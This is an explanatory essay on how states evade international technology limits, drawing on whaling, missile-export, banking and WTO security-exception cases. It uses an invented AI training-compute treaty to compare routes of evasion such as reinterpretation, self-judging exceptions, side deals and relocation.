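# How states work around binding international limits on advanced technology

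## What counts as evading an international rule

Governments limit dangerous technology through treaties, informal promises to one another about what they will export, and laws that bind their own companies. A limit that suited a government when it signed may become a burden later. The government can then keep obeying, break the rule openly or in secret, or leave the agreement. It can also evade the rule, which means keeping to its wording while defeating the purpose for which states wrote it.

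Asylum claims in Britain by people from the Czech Republic rose in the late 1990s. In 2001, Britain agreed with the Czech government to station British immigration officers at Prague airport, where they refused entry to likely asylum seekers, most of them Roma. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country. The people the officers stopped had not left the Czech Republic, so on a literal reading the Convention did not cover them, and British courts repeatedly accepted that reading.

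### The letter and the purpose

In *Evading international law*, the political scientist Buzas (2017) uses the Prague case to develop a definition of evasion. A state evades a rule when it knowingly complies with the rule's letter but not its purpose, in order to reduce an inconvenient obligation in an arguably legal way. The letter is the text of the treaty's working articles. The purpose is the treaty's broad aim, which drafters usually put in the preamble or in a list of general obligations. A state can comply with both, either one, or neither, and Buzas illustrates these four possibilities with the international whaling convention.

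| | Serves the purpose | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps to the letter** | Compliance: Australia respects the quotas or stops whaling | Evasion: Japan hunts commercially under permits for scientific research |
| **Breaks the letter** | Good-faith failure: a storm cuts off the radio and ships hunt on after the season has closed | Deliberate breach: Soviet fleets disregard quotas, size limits and closed seasons |

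Breach means conduct that the wording forbids, so it covers the whole bottom row of the table. The table leaves out withdrawal because a state that gives notice under a treaty's exit clause is following the treaty, and once the notice period ends, it has no obligation left to break or evade.

Intent is the hard part to establish. One method is to look for conduct that makes little sense except as a way around a rule. The first Basel Accord, the 1988 standard on how much capital banks must hold, required banks to hold capital against credit guarantees lasting more than a year, so banks wrote guarantees for 364 days and repeatedly renewed them just before they lapsed. The other method is to find people who admit their intent. A senior French official told Buzas that the government had kept strictly within European law on free movement while using all the leeway it allowed.

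Evasion differs from using flexibility that the drafters intended. States write escape clauses, exit clauses and deliberately loose wording into treaties as insurance against an uncertain future, and a state that uses them in good faith is complying. For Buzas, the difference depends on how much room the drafters allowed. If they allowed about the right amount, with criteria that others can check, abuse can be identified as a breach. If they allowed too much, states can use the exception itself to evade the rule. Article VIII of the whaling convention, for example, lets each state issue research permits as it sees fit and exempts the catch from the other rules. Japan launched its research programme in 1987, right after a ban on commercial whaling took effect. Under that programme and its successor, it killed more than 10,000 whales, and the successor produced two peer-reviewed papers.

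Where drafters allow too little room, people find gaps that nobody planned. The Basel Accord required banks to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of their ordinary loans, or $8,000 on a $100,000 pool. A bank could repackage the pool so that most of the default risk sat in a slice worth, say, $5,000, guarantee that slice and sell the rest to investors. It then had to hold at most $5,000 in capital, though it still carried most of the risk. *Emergent Flexibility in Institutional Development* (2020) uses the term "emergent flexibility" for room in an institution that no drafter intended.

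The definition depends heavily on a rule's purpose, which states can dispute. The whaling convention began with two aims, the conservation of whales and the orderly development of the whaling industry. Buzas treats conservation as the primary one, because the aim shifted as more non-whaling states joined. A Japanese official could reply that the text still contains both, and on that view the charge of evasion is weaker. The accepted reading of a rule's text can also change. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010. Four years later the Court interpreted Article VIII in light of the convention's purpose and found that Japan had violated the ban through conduct that had been arguably legal for some 25 years. Whether conduct counts as compliance, evasion or violation therefore depends on who interprets the agreement, and many agreements give no one the authority to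 do so.

### Four routes around an invented treaty

An invented treaty makes the usual routes easier to compare. Suppose a group of states, including those with the most advanced AI industries, ratify a Compute Treaty. The aim stated in its preamble is to keep any party from building AI systems too powerful for people to control. Article 1 forbids a party to train an AI model with more than 10^26 FLOP or to let anyone do so on its territory. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total used to make a model is its training compute. Article 2 permits any action a party considers necessary for its essential security. Article 3 lets parties run joint projects and agree among themselves how to count them.

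A state reinterprets a rule when it announces that an unchanged text now permits what states had previously read it to restrict. For example, one party announces that "train" in Article 1 refers only to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. All the parties had also counted the later stages, which sharpen the model's reasoning or teach it to follow instructions. The party's leading company uses 0.9 x 10^26 FLOP on pre-training and 0.6 x 10^26 on later training. The government reports only the pre-training figure, so the model passes, although the total of 1.5 x 10^26 is 50% over the cap.

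Missile exporters have had this kind of dispute. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal group of exporting states, applies its strictest guidelines to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. France and Britain sold the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile, the Black Shaheen. They calculated its range at sea level and got less than 300 kilometres. The United States calculated the range at altitude, got more than 400 kilometres, and considered the sale a violation. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, members standardised the calculation in 2002, after the sale. The United States has since reinterpreted the same guidelines for drones on its own, in 2020 and again in 2025.

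Article 2 is a self-judging exception, meaning that the party that invokes it also decides whether it applies. A government could train a military model with 5 x 10^26 FLOP, five times the cap, and declare the project essential to its security. Because the exception depends on what that government considers necessary, the other parties could do little more than question its honesty.

Two other parties make a side arrangement, a separate deal that weakens the wider rule for them. They agree under Article 3 that each will count half of any model they train together. They train one with 1.6 x 10^26 FLOP, and each reports 0.8 x 10^26. Each reported figure is under the cap, although the model exceeds it by 60 per cent. A state can also use a side arrangement to exempt a favoured partner from a rule it still applies to everyone else.

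Relocation avoids a rule without requiring a clever reading of its text. Article 1 applies only within a party's territory, so a company from a party state can rent a data centre in a country outside the treaty, train a model there with 3 x 10^26 FLOP and bring the finished model home as a file. Britain did something similar when it moved its border check to Prague. Australia did so without moving anything, by passing a law that excluded thousands of islands from its territory for immigration purposes, so that asylum seekers who landed there had arguably not arrived in Australia.

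By contrast, a government would breach the Compute Treaty if it accepted that all stages of training count toward the limit, trained with 1.5 x 10^26 FLOP and reported 0.9 x 10^26. It would be lying about conduct that Article 1 forbids. A government that withdraws and then trains at any scale has not breached the treaty, but its withdrawal releases the other parties from their promises to it.

Better drafting would prevent some evasion. Reinterpretation and the security exception both depend on unilateral latitude, which is a state's freedom under a rule to decide for itself what the rule requires. A definition of training compute that listed every stage would have prevented the 0.9 x 10^26 trick. Buzas recommends tighter texts with broad clauses against evasion, and outside courts that interpret them by their purpose. He concedes that this would give judges more discretion and leave states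 less certain about what they have agreed to.

### Treaties, promises and national law

Whether such conduct is unlawful depends on the kind of rule. *The Concept of Legalization* (2003) distinguishes three features of a rule: obligation (whether it legally binds states), precision (how clearly its wording defines the required conduct) and delegation (whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply it). A rule can be high on one and low on another.

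A treaty in force creates a legal obligation, so a government that wants to avoid it without the consequences of a breach needs an interpretation that other governments' lawyers can take seriously. A political commitment is a promise between governments that creates no legal obligation, so no government can breach it in the legal sense. Its wording may still be exact, and governments do argue that they have kept to it, as France and Britain did over the Black Shaheen. These arguments can be weaker than those about a treaty, because no court will test them.

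National law binds the companies and people within a state's reach, and they are the ones who evade it, since the government that made the law can usually amend it or issue a licence instead. The classes can connect, as they did with the Basel Accord, a non-binding international standard that more than 100 states turned into domestic regulation, which banks then evaded. Unlike ordinary national law, European Union law also binds governments, and no single member state can rewrite it.

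The main agreements on nuclear, missile and dual-use exports (dual-use goods have both civilian and military applications) fall into these classes as follows.

- The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is a binding treaty.
- The MTCR is a political commitment among 35 states, and by the MTCR's own account it has no regime-wide provisions on compliance or verification, the means by which one party checks on another.
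- The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a political commitment among 48 governments, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group itself describes as voluntary and not legally binding.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, on conventional arms and dual-use goods, is a political commitment among 42 states, and the Wassenaar Arrangement leaves every decision on a transfer to the exporting state alone.

The MTCR, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement are supplier regimes, informal groups of exporting states that agree on common guidelines and apply them through national law. Brockmann and Héau explain in *The multilateral export control regimes* that members adopt the guidelines and control lists by consensus and are bound by them only politically. The MTCR guidelines set a strong presumption of denial for the most sensitive items, meaning that a government should refuse the export unless it has a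 strong reason to allow it. They absolutely prohibit exporting the factories that make those items, but even this prohibition has no legal force.

Binding and non-binding rules also depend on each other. Article III.2 of the NPT sets conditions on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing certain nuclear materials, but the treaty does not define the phrase. According to a United Nations conference paper (2005), supplier states formed a group, later known as the Zangger Committee, to work out a definition, and the group decided that its decisions would not be legally binding on its members. In practice, the treaty obligation therefore depends on a definition that no state has a legal duty to follow.

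States can also put controls into binding law when they cannot agree on them in a non-binding arrangement. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a political commitment whose members decide by consensus, and a Russian veto blocked several additions to its control lists. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey of 2025, describes a growing number of states adopting the blocked controls on their own. On 8 September 2025, the European Commission added some of the blocked items, including advanced computing circuits, to the EU's binding control list, subject to objections from the European Parliament. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes this step as a way to sidestep the veto.

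No treaty in force specifically limits the export of AI chips or specifically requires anyone to test frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Chip controls come from national and EU law, and the firmest testing duties come from the EU's AI Act. The closest treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not single out chips or frontier models. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in mid-June 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026 but no date of entry into force.

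### Six questions for comparing cases

Buzas expects states to evade a rule when the alternatives are damaging, unavailable or ineffective, so assessing what a state gained from evasion means comparing it with what the state would have got by obeying the rule, breaking it or leaving the agreement. Some of the gain may be domestic. *Is the Good News About Law Compliance Good News About Norm Compliance?* (Buzas 2018) describes governments caught between one group that wants a norm violated and another that wants it kept, and technical compliance gives each group something.

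The terms "train", "range" and "especially designed or prepared" were all vague enough to leave room for argument. To evade a rule, a state also needs lawyers who can find the gap and defend it, which may be why the evaders in Buzas's cases tend to have ample legal resources and to respect the law, at least outwardly.

The whaling judgment suggests that it helps to have an outside court with authority to interpret the rule. But Duroy's *When intelligence accountability backfires*, which examines how liberal democracies justify intelligence operations that have come to light, argues that when other states accept a justification, the rule may become both clearer and more permissive. A court that endorses a justification can make the next evasion easier. Duroy's argument covers only intelligence, where states rarely hold each other to account, so it may not apply to arms or trade. Still, we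 can conclude little from the presence of a court until we know how it interprets the rule.

A higher chance of detection can lead a state to evade a rule instead of breaking it, because evasion often happens in the open. In 2010 the French interior ministry secretly told prefects to give priority to Roma in evictions and expulsions. The memo leaked, and the European Commission threatened to take France to court. France dropped all reference to the Roma and relied on payments of 300 euros per adult and 100 per child for leaving "voluntarily", and the Commission suspended its action. Detection had ended the breach and made evasion the better option for France. Closer monitoring of a compute cap could likewise lead states to evade the cap instead of breaching it.

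Legal penalties apply to breaches, so states that evade a rule without breaking it avoid most of them, though shaming still has some effect. Members of the whaling commission passed more than 30 resolutions against Japan's whaling programme. These probably reduced the catch but did not end it. Punishment can also come from outside the agreement. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has no penalties of its own, but US law allows sanctions on countries that export items the regime restricts, and the United States has used such sanctions against China, which is not a member.

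Competition from non-members makes a state's intent harder to judge. A limit on exports costs its members more when a non-member will make the sale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists China's spread of drones among the reasons for the American reinterpretation of 2020. A state in that position can argue that its restraint no longer serves the purpose of the rule, and it may be sincere.

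### What different kinds of evidence can show

Treaty texts and court judgments show which moves a rule leaves open and how judges have responded to them, but not how often governments make those moves. Researchers can use formal models, which describe states mathematically as players choosing among options, to work out when evading a rule serves a state better than obeying or breaching it. The results are only as reliable as the models' assumptions about what states want and know.

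Statistical studies of many states have particular difficulty with evasion. Buzas calls evasion a false positive because a dataset that records only whether conduct matched the text of a rule will count it as compliance. High compliance may also mean that an agreement has little depth, meaning that it asks states to do little they would not have done anyway. There is also a selection effect, since the states that join an agreement are often already inclined to keep it. Survey experiments avoid the selection effect by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story, which isolates what changes people's opinions. However, opinions about an imagined treaty are limited evidence of how a cabinet would decide about a real one.

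Case histories come closest to establishing motive, because they can draw on memos, interviews and the order of events, but they over-represent episodes that somebody exposed. Buzas chose cases that already met his conditions for evasion and offers them as tests of plausibility, not as proof. They show that evasion happens and how it works, but not how often. The AI record is short, and much of it concerns companies working around national export law rather than states working around treaties they have signed.

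## What treaty texts and courts allow

General treaty law, which applies whatever a treaty is about, partly determines how far a government may rely on the treaty's wording. States wrote most of this law down in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States never ratified the convention, but the convention's main rules also count as customary law, which binds states that are not parties. World Trade Organization (WTO) panels, for example, use its rules of interpretation in trade disputes, including those involving the United States.

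The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only binding treaties, so a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which is not a treaty, does not have to meet the convention's rules when it makes a private deal with a buyer. The convention does not cover national export laws either, but under Article 27 a government cannot use domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty.

### Good faith

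Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to perform a treaty in good faith. Article 31 requires interpreters to read it in good faith too, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble. Interpreters also consider how the parties have since applied the treaty, if that practice shows they agree on its meaning. Under Article 32, they can use the drafting history to confirm a reading or clarify an obscure passage.

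One party to the invented Compute Treaty claimed that the treaty's cap on training covered only pre-training. That claim looks weak under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Engineers also use "train" for the later stages, the preamble states the aim of preventing systems too powerful for people to control, and all the parties previously counted every stage toward the cap. A judge would probably reject the new reading, but the treaty gives no judge the authority to hear the case.

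Courts have been unwilling to rule that deliberately defeating a treaty's purpose always breaches the duty to perform it in good faith. Good faith can help a court choose between readings that the text allows, but it rarely adds a duty that the text omits. In a 1988 judgment between Nicaragua and Honduras, the International Court of Justice said that good faith does not create an obligation where none would otherwise exist. Britain's highest court took the same view in its 2004 ruling on the Prague airport checks. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, saw no bad faith in a state that takes a treaty to mean what it says and declines to do more. The government still lost, because its officers had treated Roma travellers less favourably than others, which British race relations law forbade.

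### Side deals and exits

Article 41 sets out when some of the parties to a treaty may change it among themselves, including through a side arrangement. The change is lawful if the treaty provides for it. If the treaty neither provides for it nor prohibits it, the change must not affect the other parties' rights or obligations, or concern a provision so central that departing from it would undermine the purpose of the whole treaty. In general, the parties making the change must notify the others beforehand.

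Article 3 of the Compute Treaty lets parties agree among themselves how to count joint projects. Without that clause, Article 41 of the Vienna Convention would allow two parties to agree to inspect each other's data centres, but not to count only half the compute used to train any joint model. Every other party joined on the promise that nobody would exceed 10^26 FLOP, and the cap is the core of the treaty. With Article 3 in place, the two parties can claim that the treaty provides for their counting deal, and Article 41 then adds little beyond the duty to notify. A loosely worded permission can therefore remove a protection that general law would have given the other parties, who would have to argue that the drafters wrote Article 3 to prevent double counting and that good faith confines it to that use.

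The test still has gaps. It covers only deals between parties to the treaty. A party that makes a deal with a non-party remains bound to the other parties by the original treaty, so the issue becomes whether the deal breaches that treaty. No one can challenge a secret arrangement until someone discovers it. A treaty can also make side deals unnecessary by including the exemption in its own provisions, as nuclear safeguards agreements do for naval reactors.

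A state may prefer to withdraw from a treaty altogether. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, the presumption under Article 56 is that a state cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A state withdrawing on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

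Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. If a country outside the Compute Treaty trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the parties would give up more by complying, but their obligations would stay the same, so Article 62 would probably not release them. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use the rule to abandon a dam project shared with Slovakia, even though the communist governments that had agreed on the dams had fallen.

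### The security exception in trade law

General international law gives states few ways to escape a treaty obligation, so governments that want more freedom negotiate exceptions into the treaty. The best-known exception, dating from 1947, is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods. If Article XXI applies to a trade measure, nothing in the GATT prevents a government from taking it, including the rules against discrimination and export bans.

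*Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a case that Ukraine brought against Russia, was the first WTO panel ruling to interpret Article XXI. The panel divided the power to decide whether the article applies between the state invoking it and WTO panels.

| Part of Article XXI | What it covers | Who decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Withholding information if the member considers that disclosure would harm its essential security | The panel did not rule on this |
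| (b), opening words | Action the member "considers necessary" to protect "its essential security interests" | The member, in good faith |
| (b)(i) | Such action relating to nuclear material | A panel |
| (b)(ii) | Such action relating to arms, or to other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military | A panel |
| (b)(iii) | Such action in time of war or another "emergency in international relations" | A panel |
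| (c) | Action under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security | The panel did not rule on this |

The argument was about how much the words "which it considers" let the member decide for itself. They might let it judge only whether its measure is necessary, or also let it define its own security interests. On the widest reading, the member would also decide whether there was a war or an emergency, and paragraph (b) would be wholly self-judging.

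### Russia's transit bans

In 2014 Ukraine's government changed, Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. The new government signed an association agreement with the European Union. From January 2016, Russia no longer let goods bound for Kazakhstan cross directly from Ukraine. Lorries and trains had to enter through Belarus, with seals and registration cards that officials checked along the way. In July 2016 Russia extended these rules to goods bound for the Kyrgyz Republic and banned the transit of many goods altogether.

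Ukraine argued that these measures violated the GATT's guarantee of free transit. Russia offered no defence on the substance. It said it had acted in an emergency and that the panel should do no more than record this. The United States, which took part as a third party, also argued that the panel could not review the matter.

The panel rejected this because the three sub-clauses of paragraph (b) limit when a member may invoke security, and they would limit nothing if the member alone decided whether they applied.

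The drafting history supported the same conclusion. In 1947 the American delegation, which proposed the clause, was divided over who should interpret it. The War Department's representative wanted each country to interpret it for itself, but others feared that some countries would abuse that freedom, and they won a vote. A Dutch delegate then worried that his government could call the unsigned peace treaties an emergency and protect Dutch farmers on that basis. An American delegate replied that a general exception for security interests would allow "anything under the sun", so the drafters had tried to limit the clause to real security needs.

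Part of the same exchange supports the American side, however. The delegate told Australia that nobody could claim that action under the exception violated the agreement, although a country harmed by such action should be able to seek redress. The panel concluded from the debate that security measures remain open to dispute settlement, but a reader could equally conclude that the drafters had compensation in mind rather than findings of breach.

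Under the panel's standard of review, judges decide for themselves whether an emergency exists. They look for armed conflict, the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not qualify. The member defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and cannot relabel trade interests as security interests. The further the emergency is from war, the more precisely the member must describe those interests. It does not have to prove that its measures were necessary, only that they have a plausible connection to the emergency.

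Russia passed this test without saying much. It described its emergency to the panel as a "hypothetical question" about unrest and refugees near a border, and pointed to a Ukrainian document that mentioned Crimea and the fighting. The panel called Russia's account of its interests "minimally satisfactory", noted that the United Nations General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict, and found that the exception covered every measure. It added that in normal times Ukraine would have made out a case that Russia had broken the transit rules. WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019, according to a case note also titled *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*.

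A test of plausibility catches only crude pretexts, so a government with mixed motives will usually pass. Ukraine said that Russia was retaliating for Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union, and the evidence showed that the 2016 measures were an immediate response to that agreement. The panel considered this only part of the explanation, since Ukraine's turn towards Europe was connected to the wider conflict. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic analysis of the case, finds obvious economic motives behind the restrictions and questions whether Russia applied them in good faith.

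The panel also considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency. Russia could therefore rely on a crisis in which the General Assembly had condemned its occupation of Crimea. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, by contrast, bars a state from relying on a change of circumstances that its own breach caused.

### The steel and aluminium cases

In 2018 the United States put extra duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium under Section 232 of its Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports on security grounds. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each complained to the WTO, and the same three panellists heard all four cases (Raja, 2022, *Trade*).

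American lawyers argued that Article XXI(b) is self-judging as a whole. In the *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative, they said that the phrase "taken in time of" describes the action a member may take, and that the clause leaves the judgment about that action to the member. According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), they kept to this position but argued in their closing statements that there had been an emergency anyway. The complainants objected to how late this argument came.

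The United States argued that a worldwide glut of steel and aluminium was an emergency that justified its duties. Its evidence included the G7's 2018 communiqué, which stressed the need to avoid excess capacity. In its report on China's complaint, the WTO (2022) panel required critical or serious international tensions and did not find that the glut met that standard. The security exception therefore did not excuse the duties, which broke American commitments on maximum tariffs and equal treatment of WTO members.

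*Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022) discusses how the analysis would have gone if the United States had named a different emergency. Rivalry with China would have been closer to the situations the 2019 panel described, but that rivalry would have been harder to connect with duties on metal from Norway and Switzerland.

The rulings had no practical effect. The USTR (2022) rejected them on the day they appeared, saying that the WTO has no authority to second-guess a member on national security. In January 2023 the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear a case since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments. WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and the losing side has no duty to comply until they adopt it. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal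 WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* notes that the appeal suspended the disputes indefinitely. By Buzas's definition, this comes close to evasion of the dispute rules, because the United States used its treaty right to appeal to a body it had disabled.

Other governments also file appeals that no body exists to hear. In *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) said the EU would elaborate on its November 2025 appeal once there was a body to hear it. Panels still issue reports, including one in January 2026 on China's complaint about American tax credits, which South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) discusses. But a losing government can usually suspend the result by appealing.

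The United States also said it would seek an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI to change how members read the security exception. Under its approach, a country harmed by a security measure could bring only a non-violation claim, a complaint that a lawful measure has deprived it of a benefit it was entitled to expect. The government that imposed the measure could keep it in place. The American delegate told Australia something similar in 1947.

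### China's complaint about chip controls

On 12 December 2022, three days after the steel reports, China began a WTO dispute (DS615) over American controls on advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. China claimed, among other things, that the controls broke the GATT rules on equal treatment of members and on export restrictions, according to the USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*.

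A WTO dispute starts with consultations, and the complainant can ask for a panel if they fail. Taiwan and Russia asked to join the consultations in China's case against the US chip controls. In its reply to Taiwan, the USTR reserved its position that national security is not open to WTO review. The American docket lists the case as pending, with no panel and no entry after 9 February 2023, so nobody has ruled on whether the controls are compatible with the GATT. China may have seen little point in winning a report that the United States could leave unresolved by appealing it.

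The American defence would probably be stronger than it was on steel. Paragraph (b)(ii) covers goods that supply a military "directly or indirectly", and it does not require an emergency. However, the 2019 panel read "relating to" in that clause as requiring a close and genuine relationship between the measure and its aim, not just a plausible one. Because a weapons laboratory and a film studio can use the same chip, a panel would have to decide how much civilian trade a government may block to stop military trade.

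### The whaling judgment

A court can review permissions that a state grants itself, if the state has accepted the court's authority. Permits under Article VIII of the whaling convention must be "for purposes of scientific research", but the government that issues them sets whatever limits and conditions it "thinks fit". Japan argued that this left the scientific judgment to Japan. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice agreed that the government chose the limits and conditions, but held that whether a programme was for scientific research could not depend simply on that government's perception. In 2019, the WTO panel similarly left some judgments under Article XXI to the state and reviewed others itself.

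The Court then asked whether the design and operation of Japan's programme were reasonable given its stated scientific aims. Japan planned to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Over the first seven seasons it took 18 fin whales in total and no humpbacks, and in the 2012–13 season it took only 103 minkes. Japan still maintained that the research was producing useful results. The Court therefore doubted that science had ever required the larger numbers. By twelve votes to four, it found that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

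This test does not require proof of intent. The judges said that the motives of individual officials were not decisive, and they compared the claims made for the programme with what was done under it. They declined to choose between the convention's two aims. Their method is stricter than the plausibility test in the Russian case because it examines whether the programme's methods fit its stated purpose.

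The judgment ended the permits for that programme, but in 2015 Japan started a new one with a quota of 333 minke whales a year. The judgment also gave Japan a reason to avoid another review. Also in 2015, it withdrew its consent to be taken to the Court over marine living resources. It left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters.

### Should states judge for themselves?

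Supporters of self-judging clauses argue that governments will not let outsiders decide what their survival requires, and that without such a clause they would stay out of the treaty or agree only to weaker duties. The 2019 panel accepted that escape clauses had seemed necessary to secure the widest possible acceptance of the trade agreements. A government may also be unable to justify a measure without revealing secrets, as Russia claimed.

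The early record partly supports this side. The WTO panel surveyed how members had used the emergency clause since 1948 and found that a significant majority of cases involved armed conflict or acute crisis, not disguised protectionism. Governments had shown restraint for decades without any panel ruling on the clause. However, the survey covers only measures that somebody raised openly, and the steel duties show that the restraint could end.

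Opponents reply that a duty is barely a duty if a government can set it aside by its own declaration. One American delegate said in 1947 that it would be better to abandon the whole charter than to include such a legal escape. The panel similarly argued that a wholly self-judging clause would make members' obligations depend on their own will.

It is unclear from history whether states would refuse to join without such clauses. The American delegation voted for wording that limited each country's discretion, and the United States joined the GATT. But the USTR says the United States has denied for over 70 years that the WTO can review national security matters, so the United States may never have accepted the bargain that the panel found in the text.

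A clause that lets the state judge necessity while others check the circumstances seems the better compromise, provided someone can check them. The Compute Treaty's security exception lists no circumstances. A court that followed the 2019 panel could ask only whether the state had acted in good faith and whether its measure was plausible, and a military model trained with five times the permitted compute would probably pass both tests. Drafters can also exclude security from a rule's scope, as the EU's AI Act does, which gives a court even less to review.

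A treaty's text does not show whether a government will use the leeway it allows. A lawyer in 1986 could have learned from Article VIII of the whaling convention that Japan was allowed to issue research permits, but not whether it would.

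## What formal models predict about evasion

Political scientists model a government's decision whether to use a gap in a treaty as a choice between what it gains now and what it may lose later. A disagreement from the 1990s about why states keep their agreements underlies these models. One side thinks that most failures to comply are unintended and that states can resolve them by talking. The other thinks that states comply with most agreements because most agreements require little of them.

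### Ambiguity, capacity and delay

Chayes and Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that nobody can measure how often states comply with treaties in general. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh one record against the other. They instead assume that states tend to comply, because this assumption helps anyone trying to improve compliance. They also find it plausible, since ministries save effort by following an established rule, governments negotiate treaties until the terms roughly suit them, and officials feel obliged to obey the law.

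On this view, states that fall short seldom set out to defy the rule. The wording may be vague because the drafters could not foresee every case or agree on anything clearer. Some governments lack money or expertise. Four years after states signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not report it without technical help. Large economic changes also take time, so an early check can make a state look like a violator when it is only late.

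Chayes and Chayes recommend technical and financial help, more openness about what each state is doing, and better ways to settle disputes about what a treaty means. Except in egregious cases, they think sanctions are costly and may not work. A treaty can survive some violations, just as American highways work well enough when drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit.

Chayes and Chayes take an example of evasion from trade policy. The GATT prohibits import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers invented a "voluntary" arrangement under which private Japanese firms limited their own sales. The United States had imposed no official quota, and Chayes and Chayes leave open whether it had violated the GATT. They think states often argue for convenient readings in good faith, though they concede in a footnote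 that deliberate evasion is often involved.

One proposed remedy is persuasion, in which other governments ask a state for an explanation and examine each excuse until it has to conform or break the rule openly. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of national territory, but the Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. It claimed that the radar tracked objects in space, but after years of argument it admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate it. The United States had also made progress on future arms agreements conditional on resolving the issue, so persuasion may not have been the only cause.

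### Depth and punishment

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that a high rate of compliance may reflect undemanding treaties more than states' willingness to cooperate. Their position, which others call the enforcement school, opposes what they named the managerial school. They imagine a school board member who counts orchestras' mistakes at concerts. Orchestras that have lost 75 per cent of their rehearsals make no more mistakes than others, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that these orchestras now play easier music. They argue that states similarly choose treaties that are easy to comply with.

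A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Researchers can estimate depth by comparing the treaty's terms with the situation at signing or with the earlier trend. By this measure, the main American–Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s were shallow. The 1972 interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number. SALT II, signed in 1979, reduced launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Montreal Protocol also looks shallow, because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification.

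Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries that each start with a 100 per cent tariff. Deeper mutual cuts benefit both, but the one-off gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the agreement. When one country cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a set number of periods. If both countries value a payoff in the next period at 95 per cent of the same payoff now, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, and even a permanent one cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent.

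The historical evidence for these models is mixed. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded a lot and had no effective enforcement, and Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 per cent over its announced size. Trade rules became more demanding as their enforcement improved. Under the GATT, a losing government could block a panel's report. The WTO's negotiators lowered more barriers and made the adoption of reports automatic unless every member objected. A losing government can now block a report again by appealing to the empty Appellate Body, so the theory predicts that members will increasingly break the WTO's more demanding commitments.

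The treaties that cut American and Soviet forces around the end of the Cold War are harder to fit to the theory. The first strategic arms reduction treaty (START) cut delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent, with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements need little enforcement, but suggest that this one may have been shallower than it looks because the political system that had built those arsenals was disappearing. That may be right, but the theory is hard to test if researchers can reclassify each counterexample as shallow. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, but they still favour enforcement because governments know better how to use it than how to use those other influences.

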